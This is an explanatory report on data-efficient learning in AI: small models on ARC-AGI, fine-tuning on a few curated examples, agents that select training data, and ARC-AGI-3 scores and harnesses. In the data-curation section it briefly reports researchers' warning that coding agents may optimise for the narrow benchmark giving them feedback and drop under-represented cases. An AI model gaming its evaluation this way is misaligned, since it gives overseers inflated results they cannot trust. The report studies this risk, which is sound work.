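Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that test whether a system can find a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Large language models now do very well on the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but their training data may have included many similar puzzles. Small models trained only on ARC puzzles are better evidence of what a model can learn from limited data.

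The strongest of these results comes from a model with 75 million weights, which the technology company Cognizant trained and tested in a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the model solved about 76 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one of two attempts, but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. An ensemble of eight models raised the scores to about 80 and 22 per cent. Both versions use the same kind of grid, but Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and that its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility.

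Other small models show a similar drop. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that a small model called HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when tested on unpublished puzzles. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as HRM, whose inventors had emphasised its two-level architecture. Repeatedly refining an answer, especially during training, mattered much more than that architecture.

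Cognizant's designers built considerable knowledge of the puzzles into their model. Each cell is labelled with its row, column and grid number, so the model doesn't have to discover that a line of tokens represents a two-dimensional grid. Simple checks also discard answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output grids. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde measured how much such choices matter in a similar model, which scored 44 per cent. Replacing the grid coordinates with positions along a line reduced the score to 24 per cent. Training on each puzzle separately reduced it to 20 per cent, so more than half of the score depended on learning from many puzzles together.

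Both developers also trained on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers to the test grids. The rules allow this, but a model that relies on it has to train on new puzzles before it can solve them. Such training can account for most of a score. Without this training, a model with 50 million weights in *arc tiny transformer models* solved 9 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a single attempt. With extra training on the examples and 128 candidate answers per puzzle, one of its top two answers was right for 48 per cent of the puzzles.

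Augmentation turns a small collection of puzzles into a large one by changing details that don't affect the rule. Developers rotate and reflect the grids and swap their colours. If black stays fixed, the 9! arrangements of the other nine colours and 8 orientations of the grid give 2.9 million versions of one puzzle. This is how small models can train for so long on so few puzzles. The standard procedure for the Tiny Recursive Model takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), for a total of about 576 million examples from at most a few thousand public puzzles.

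The extra versions teach the model what people already know, that colour and orientation don't matter as long as they change consistently throughout a puzzle. They contain no new rules. The firm could make extra versions of its 50 claims in the same way, by changing the employees' names. But if it also changed the currencies while keeping the budget codes, it would teach the agent that foreign claims need no special treatment, and more copies would reinforce the mistake.

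Case and Danger went furthest in replacing data with design. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for a short program that explains the examples, starting from concepts they wrote by hand. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Cognizant's single trained model does only slightly better.

### What took the place of data

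Each of these methods saves real data at the expense of something else:

| Method | Reported result | Exchanged for real data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small winner, 2025 | One point above the baseline | Human design of the training task |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | Equal to 3.75 times the data | Computation |
| 960 passes (Mandal and colleagues) | Equal to 12.9 times the data of a weaker baseline | Computation |
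| Cellular automata | 29 to 38 per cent less text | Synthetic data |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60 per cent of the gain from 20 times the text | Synthetic data and computation |
| TabPFN | Half the rows needed by the best older method | Synthetic data from a generator that people designed |
| 75-million-weight model (Cognizant) | 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Human design, augmentation and computation |

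Computation is the easiest of these for a firm with 50 claims to buy, but it can only help a model learn more from those claims. Synthetic data and human design can prepare a model for airline refunds that don't appear in the 50 claims, but only if someone knows refunds need special treatment and builds that knowledge in.

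## Experiments: adding a small curated dataset to a pretrained model

Most developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, and several teams have tested how few examples fine-tuning needs. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the slogan "less is more" after its developers used 1,000 carefully chosen examples to teach a pretrained model to respond well to users' requests. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe that task as mainly a matter of format and style, since the model already had the general knowledge it needed. They tried the same approach on difficult mathematics, for which developers typically used tens or hundreds of thousands of worked solutions.

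### A thousand worked solutions

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 817 mathematics problems with long, detailed solutions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on two much larger public datasets. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong secondary-school students. Another test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.

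| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

The paper's headline advantage of 40.5 points is over NuminaMath, which made the model worse than no fine-tuning. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that also generated some of LIMO's. LIMO leads OpenThoughts by 14.5 points on average and by about 7 points, or roughly two problems, on AIME.

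Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions, mostly from mathematics and science. Each came with a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Budget forcing raised it further, to 56.7 per cent. In this technique, a program blocks the stop marker when the model is about to stop reasoning and adds the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake. This further gain comes from extra computation when the model is used and needs no more training data.

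The two teams tested the same model on the same exam before fine-tuning it and got scores of 16.5 and 26.7 per cent. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, with some randomness in the answers, while Muennighoff and colleagues took one attempt without randomness. The exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three correct answers. The gains from fine-tuning are much larger than this, but a lead of two problems is weak evidence that one dataset is better than another.

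Choosing the examples well mattered in both experiments. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions at random, only for variety, or only for the length of their traces, the model did much worse than when they combined quality, difficulty and variety. Training on their full pool of 59,000 questions gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000. *LIMR* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning, training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

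More data can still help when it comes from a better source. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, and another model scored 63.3 per cent with 17,000. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could do as well. Their model came close to the 60.0 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the Google model that generated its traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that they replaced those traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 for a follow-up called s1.1, and got a better model. The limit on what a model could learn from the 1,000 questions therefore depended partly on which model generated the answers.

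### Demonstrations for agents

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, on 78 demonstrations of software development and research. Each demonstration records a whole piece of work, including the request, the reasoning, and every tool call and its result. The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million. On AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program in stages, the model's score rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. The same data raised the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0 to 34.3 per cent.

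The team also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing sets of demonstrations. The model scored 47.8 per cent with 10,000 coding examples, 36.7 with 7,610 examples of web use and 29.2 with another set of 260 examples. The last two scores are lower than the model's score without fine-tuning. The smallest of the three sets produced the lowest score, so a small dataset evidently has no advantage just because it is small.

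The 78 demonstrations were also unusually similar to the test. Xiao and colleagues recorded them in SII CLI, the command-line program the model also used during testing, and chose them from the same two fields of work. The paper's example of a demonstration request asks for a browser version of the board game Gomoku, built in stages from a plain board to an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build Gomoku in the same stages. If the example was among the 78, the model had trained on part of the test.

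The paper reports that the average on other benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 57.2 per cent, but these averages also include the AgencyBench results. The seven other scores alone average 42.1 per cent before fine-tuning and 45.6 after. Without access to SII CLI, the averages are 48.7 and 50.0. Xiao and colleagues take this last gain as evidence that the model learned more than how to use one set of tools. But the gain is small, and the original model did better on these benchmarks without SII CLI than with it. Much of what the model learned from the 78 demonstrations may have been how to work in that program.

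Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *C-World*, built a practice environment for agents with 5,571 tools from 204 applications, including email and code storage. From records of 50 tasks, they took 1,170 examples of an agent's first round of actions, when it has to find the right tool for a vague request. They then fine-tuned two small models and compared the results with those from two larger datasets:

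| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Qwen2.5-7B: BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B: MCP-Universe | Qwen3-8B: BFCL | Qwen3-8B: MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.9% | 4.4% | 18.3% | 6.4% |
| Toucan | 119,000 | 27.2% | 15.3% | 27.4% | 6.7% |
| ToolACE | 11,300 | 27.1% | 2.2% | 29.5% | 3.3% |
| C-World | 1,170 | 28.6% | 15.3% | 30.1% | 8.9% |

BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and MCP-Universe tests the model on real online services. Xi and colleagues emphasise that their data beat sets up to a hundred times as large, but the margin over the better rival is between 0.02 and 2.2 points. It is safer to say that their data did about as well with far fewer examples. None of these models passes even a third of either test.

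Gan (2026), in *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, measured how performance changes with the number of demonstrations, which can help a firm decide how many to collect. The study used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating a cup and putting it on a table. The teacher, a large model called DeepSeek-v4-pro, supplied successful demonstrations, and a student model with 1.7 billion weights learned from them. Gan compared three versions of the training data. The first trained the student to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and action, and the second trained it to reproduce only the action. The third added a one-word label to each action, showing whether the agent was looking for an object, processing it or delivering it. The student then chose each action from a list of permitted ones.

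| Demonstrations | Reasoning and action | Action only | Action and stage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| 200 | 30.8% | 48.0% | 67.7% |
| 404 | 48.3% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| 808 | 48.8% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 134 tasks. The teacher completed 88.1 per cent of the same tasks. With 200 demonstrations, adding labels helped the student almost as much as doubling the data. In many of its failures, the student without labels picked up the right cup but then kept searching instead of going to the microwave. With 404 or more demonstrations, it did as well on average as the student with labels.

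The label and the list of permitted actions were both forms of prior knowledge. The label came from rules written specifically for ALFWorld, and the simulation provides the list. When the student trained on reasoning had to write its actions freely, its success rate with 404 demonstrations fell from 48.3 to 5.0 per cent. Long reasoning helped a 32-billion-weight model with mathematics, but it made this much smaller model perform worse. Gan points out that such reasoning makes the action a smaller part of what the student learns to write.

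The last 404 demonstrations added only 4.5 points and left the student 11 points behind its teacher. Gan cites an earlier system, LM-BUTLER, that scored higher in ALFWorld with a larger dataset. It reached 95 per cent with 3,553 expert demonstrations and a model one-fifth the size, although the two test procedures differed.

### What the model could already do

One explanation for such large gains is that the model already had the ability and the examples only brought it out. Ye and colleagues make this their central hypothesis. In their view, the number of examples needed depends more on how complete the model's knowledge is after pretraining than on how hard the task is. They note that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on across all subjects.

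They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 problems. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data was poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME, against 57.1 for Qwen2.5, and about 60 per cent on MATH500, against 94.8. The 817 examples therefore did not make up for the mathematics missing from its pretraining.

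Other details of these experiments fit the same explanation. Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on each. The hardest set gave 51.5 per cent on AIME. The easiest gave about 16 points less, which was still roughly double the model's original score, although solutions to easy problems contain little mathematics that the model would not have known. Only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in the s1 dataset were correct according to an automatic grader. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and the model still improved.

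Reinforcement learning provides the most extreme case. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model repeatedly attempted a single mathematics problem and was rewarded whenever its final answer was right. The MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, as high as when it was trained on more than a thousand problems. The score kept rising after the model had mastered the training problem. All but 8.6 points of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected format, and the researchers conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability. The count of one example also excludes the model's many attempts at the problem.

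Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training with incorrect or random rewards can still improve a model's score in mathematics. Correct rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points, rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement they produced had to come from the model. The team traced much of it to the model's tendency to write computer code while reasoning, without running the code. Answers with code were more often correct, and their share grew from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent during training, because the training algorithm tended to strengthen whatever the model already did often. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers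 to test such methods on more than one family of models.

Memorised test questions may explain part of the effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 question. The model reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of the questions, but for none in a test published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only training with correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

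These findings weaken the MATH500 results for LIMO and s1, which also used Qwen2.5 models. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues removed every training question that shared a run of eight words with a test question. This keeps test questions out of the 1,000 training examples but doesn't rule out their presence in Qwen's pretraining data. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues built new tests from recent Chinese examinations, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. The score rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent on problems from the 2024 national high-school league, and from 48.2 to 73.4 per cent on a graduate entrance examination. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so some of these questions could still have been in its pretraining data. But gains this large on several new tests make it unlikely that memorised answers account for most of the improvement.

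*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the difference between bringing out an ability and adding knowledge. It describes a system that fine-tunes small models automatically. In one experiment, the system raised a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 5.3 to 72.6 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. The original model scored badly because it often wrote new questions instead of choosing an answer. Learning the format raised its score to 61.3 per cent, accounting for 56 of the 67 points gained. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the same model went from about zero to 48.6 per cent and then stopped improving. The system attributed the remaining errors to the limited knowledge of such a small model.

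For a firm that wants its expense claims processed, it doesn't matter if fine-tuning only brings out a skill the model already has, such as reading receipts. But the 50 examples can't bring out the firm's own rules on airline refunds, because the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

### Where the small datasets came from

Behind each small dataset was a larger supply of material, a stronger AI model, or both:

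| Dataset | Starting material | How the examples were chosen | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: 817 problems | Tens of millions of problems | AI models removed the easier ones, and the researchers set criteria for good solutions | Human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and other models |
| Muennighoff and colleagues: 1,000 questions | 59,029 questions from 16 sources | Two Qwen models tried each question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts and sorted questions by subject | Gemini Flash Thinking |
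| Xiao and colleagues: 78 demonstrations | 60 requests from real work and several thousand written by GPT-5 | Four doctoral students checked the GPT-5 requests, and the team kept 18 | GPT-5, working with the students |
| Xi and colleagues: 1,170 samples | Records of 50 tasks in a purpose-built environment | The researchers kept valid first-round actions | AI agents |
| Gan: 404 or 808 demonstrations | Household jobs in a simulation | Only successful demonstrations counted | DeepSeek-v4-pro |

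Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 questions in s1 from a pool of 59,029, after Gemini had written a solution to each one. They first removed questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581, and then those that either Qwen model could already solve, which left 24,496. Finally, a program repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions. Because this last step depended on the solutions, the researchers couldn't have saved effort by choosing the questions first. Their method greatly reduced the computation needed for fine-tuning, but not the number of solutions needed to build the dataset.

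Ye and colleagues filtered problems for difficulty twice. They first removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then those that stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved too often. This filtering works because a program can check a mathematical answer against a known one. To learn what makes a solution useful for training, the researchers also sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five levels, based on how clearly the steps were explained and how often the writer checked the work. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst.

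The LIMI team collected 1,000 software changes from each of 100 popular code projects and gave GPT-5 a sample of 100 per project to turn into requests. Students then produced the demonstrations by working through all 78 chosen requests with GPT-5, trying each one until it succeeded. The dataset includes recoveries from mistakes but no request that ended in failure, so an agent trained on it sees no example of when to give up and ask for help.

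A stronger model supplied at least some of the answers in the first three datasets and in Gan's, so all four involve distillation. Distillation can quickly teach a skill to a smaller or cheaper model, but it is harder to apply where no existing model can do the task, or where only the firm's accountants know the right answer.

### Letting agents choose the data

If careful selection makes a small dataset work, most of the remaining work is in selecting the examples. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could do it. The agents had to choose 10,000 examples from about 665,000 image-and-text exercises. A fixed procedure then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the selection, tested it on eight benchmarks and returned the scores. Each agent could revise its selection ten times.

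Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 28.8 points, and with all 665,000 examples it averaged 37.1. A random selection of 10,000 gave 31.9. Selections of the same size by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, slightly better than two published selection methods designed by people and as good as a random selection of 100,000. They achieved 59 per cent of the gain from the full dataset with 1.5 per cent of the data. The full dataset was still clearly better, whereas in s1 the chosen 1,000 examples did about as well as the whole pool.

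The agents ran the procedure reliably and caused fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds. They were worse at research. Most of their changes were small adjustments, such as taking a few hundred more examples from one source, and only 27 per cent of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of method. Giving it a list of possible strategies raised this to 43 per cent but did not change the best score.

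Kang and colleagues then required the agent to choose a published method before each round, explain why it applied and adapt it to the task. The average rose slightly, to 34.0, and the best session reached 34.9, or 73 per cent of the full gain. In that session, the agent selected the examples that the model found hardest, then removed the very hardest because they were likely to be faulty. Requiring the agent instead to justify every change with evidence from its own earlier results lowered the average to 32.9. The researchers had to test each kind of human guidance to find out whether it helped or hurt.

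Each round also requires training and testing a model. The agents received feedback from the same eight benchmarks that determined their final scores, so some of their gain may be specific to those benchmarks. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may optimise for a narrow test or remove examples of under-represented cases, and they recommend a separate test and a review of the chosen data. The best session's filter could remove such examples, because a correctly processed airline refund can look as unusual as a mistake to a model that has seen few of them.

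Pioneer Agent automates more of the work. Given only a description of a task, it finds data, builds a test set, fine-tunes a small model and uses the remaining errors to decide what to change. Atreja and colleagues, who work at the company that built the system, report gains of between 1.6 and 83.8 points across eight benchmark experiments. The smallest gain was for a model that already scored 91.7 per cent. The largest was in detecting spam messages, where the system refined a set of 4,458 examples by adding 55 more aimed at specific errors. In a programming task, however, adding solutions written by GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 96.9 to 94.5 per cent. The system goes back to an earlier version when a change lowers the score.

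These results depend on substantial existing data and human planning. For a known benchmark, Pioneer Agent downloads the real dataset, and for reasoning tasks it has GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1 write out the steps. Its developers specified the mixture of ordinary and deliberately confusing examples, the balance between labels, and the score at which it should switch from changing the data to adjusting the training settings. The system also compared up to 13 versions of a model on the same examples used for the reported scores, which tends to make the best version look somewhat better than it is.

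Atreja and colleagues also tested whether Pioneer Agent can learn safely from a deployed model's errors when some of the records are misleading. In a simulation with mathematics problems, up to 40 per cent of the new records were harmful, for example because they contained a false premise. Retraining on all the records lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 64.7 per cent, while Pioneer Agent raised it from 75.9 to 81.2 per cent by filtering the records and rejecting versions of the model that did worse.

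Pioneer Agent's advantage was much smaller in a more tightly controlled comparison. When every record came with a correct answer, it scored 72.2 per cent on 572 test problems, against 71.2 per cent for a model trained only on clean data, a difference of about six problems. On the noisy problems, which it was designed to handle, it scored slightly lower, at 61.7 per cent against 62.6. Most of its benefit in the simulation could therefore have come from keeping bad examples out, which a firm with a small set of carefully checked claims has already done.

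## Experiments: agents that learn by acting in unfamiliar environments

The small datasets in the previous section came from people or AI models that could already do the task. An agent can also learn without prepared examples, by trying the task and seeing what happens, but it then has to work out for itself which actions are worth trying. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, measures how many actions this takes in games that are new to the agent.

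### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and sees a new grid after every action. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to limit the use of prior knowledge. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Each game's first level is an easy introduction. The designers accepted later levels only if random play solved them less than once in 10,000 tries. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, and according to *Schema* (2026), later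 levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. Another 110 games are private.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

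The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human, for instance the third best of five people who finished. If the human needed 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. In official tests an agent never gets as far as 100, because ARC Prize stops it at five times the human number. The formula limits h/a to 1.15 (originally 1), so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

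Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human on each scores only 25 per cent. Quite different agents can get the same score. For example, 63 per cent could come from an agent that finishes every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human, or from one that plays efficiently but fails most of the final levels.

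### Nine months of results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. An agent could get that by matching the human on the first level of four games out of 55 and completing nothing else. Scores rose sharply in the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
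| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July score for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize announced the December results on the 4th, and the table's figures for them are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

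ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline, using a separate set of private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. The runner-up, the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning programs are open source, so learning of this kind no longer requires access to a leading company's model. The contest scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the games differ and entrants may build software specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

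### Working out the rules

In the spring, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game in which the player has to copy a picture by turning a container to the right angle and then pouring paint from it. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls this a true local effect with a false world model, which is an internal simulation that predicts the results of an action.

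In other games, the models relied on a false analogy. GPT-5.5 saw blocks at the top of one grid and mistook the game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then spent its moves on a ball and paddle that didn't exist. In other runs, games were similarly confused with Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. The model had learned strong expectations about video games in pretraining, and in an unfamiliar game these led it to try the wrong hypothesis. An agent that has read about many accounting systems could likewise wrongly assume that a button marked "post" in a firm's own software does what it does elsewhere.

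GPT-6 Astra did much better at turning observations into general rules. ARC Prize reports that it described each game in its own compact notation, which it used to keep track of the situation and plan moves. A note from one game begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the direction of a central part, and then lists the lengths of several moving parts. Knowing the rules saves actions because the model can work out the result of a move without making it. If three keys are available and the solution takes ten moves, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. A player who knows the rules can reject nearly all of them by calculation instead of trying them on the screen.

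Some developers build this procedure into the software around a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems in which the agent writes its theory of the game as a computer program. They work roughly as follows:

1. The agent makes a few moves and saves every grid.
2. It writes a program that should predict each grid from the one before it and the chosen action.
3. It runs the program on the saved moves and corrects the program wherever a prediction is wrong.
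4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that wins.
5. It plays that sequence, and goes back to step 3 if the real game does something else.

A system called baseline1 works this way and reports a score of 99.0 per cent for $400. Retrodict, which reports 99.9 per cent for $654, must show that a proposed rule accounts for the recorded history before it can take more actions. The developers reported these scores themselves, on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and anyone can study in advance. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize published a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

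Software designed around known games may also fail on others. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game when it used software from a team at Duke University, but on another game it scored 0 both with and without that software.

A program that agrees with every recorded move can still be wrong about moves the agent hasn't tried. If a key has always pushed a block to the right, it may push all blocks that way, or only blocks of that colour. Both rules fit the record until the agent meets a block of another colour. In ARC-AGI-3 the agent can find out by trying, and a mistake adds a few actions to its count. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need explicit symbolic models such as these programs, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He considers the key open question to be how robust the ability is, and expects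 many problems in open-ended real tasks.

### What the agent remembers

The software around a model, often called a harness, passes it each new grid, carries out its actions and determines what stays in its input. The model's weights do not change while it plays ARC-AGI-3, so it loses what it has learned about a game if the harness removes that information from the input.

In July, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in the official test. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI explains that grids made up nearly all of the text. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record held about 42 grids at most, and in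 a long game the model lost its early experiments.

OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the reasoning and, when the history got too long, summarised it (compaction) instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's headline ranked this above Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. But ARC Prize's official scores come from private games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent before the change, compared with 13.3 on the public ones, so the two figures don't show which model learns better.

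ARC Prize has since tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. Its current standard version lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other version, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works out before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
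|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning improved the score and reduced the cost with the standard harness, because the model needed fewer moves, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so a good record of the game may account for much of the benefit. The published scores don't separate the effects of the adapter's two features.

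François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that developers build for the test or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that the developer reports them and their cost. By that standard, 99.9 per cent is a legitimate result for Astra together with OpenAI's software. But as TNW points out, Astra's 62.7 per cent is the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because both models got those scores with a standard harness.

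For the firm with expense claims, the combination of model and software is what matters. Suppose an agent discovers on Monday that the accounting program rejects receipts dated in the future. If the harness starts every claim with an empty record, the agent will have to rediscover this on Tuesday. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize with a different kind of memory. They gave a model the full history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. A summary can leave out a detail that only later turns out to be important, but the full history still contains it.

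### Reasons for caution about the scores

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on many games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, either by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' own numbering of colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although nothing in the input mentioned it. ARC Prize therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. This prevents a model from relying on remembered solutions, but a developer could still generate thousands of new grid games for training, and the scores can't show whether OpenAI did so. If OpenAI did, Astra's results would still show that the model quickly learns new games of a familiar type, but they would be weaker evidence of how it learns in a type of environment new to both it and its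 developers.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results. TNW cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose general index put Astra at 61, the same as the model it replaced. Astra's rate of false answers on a knowledge test fell from 92 to 51 per cent, and it did better at long office projects. It did worse than its predecessor at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. These mixed results might count against reading the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent as a general gain in learning ability, but they are only indirect evidence, because most of the tests depend more on existing knowledge than on exploring something new.

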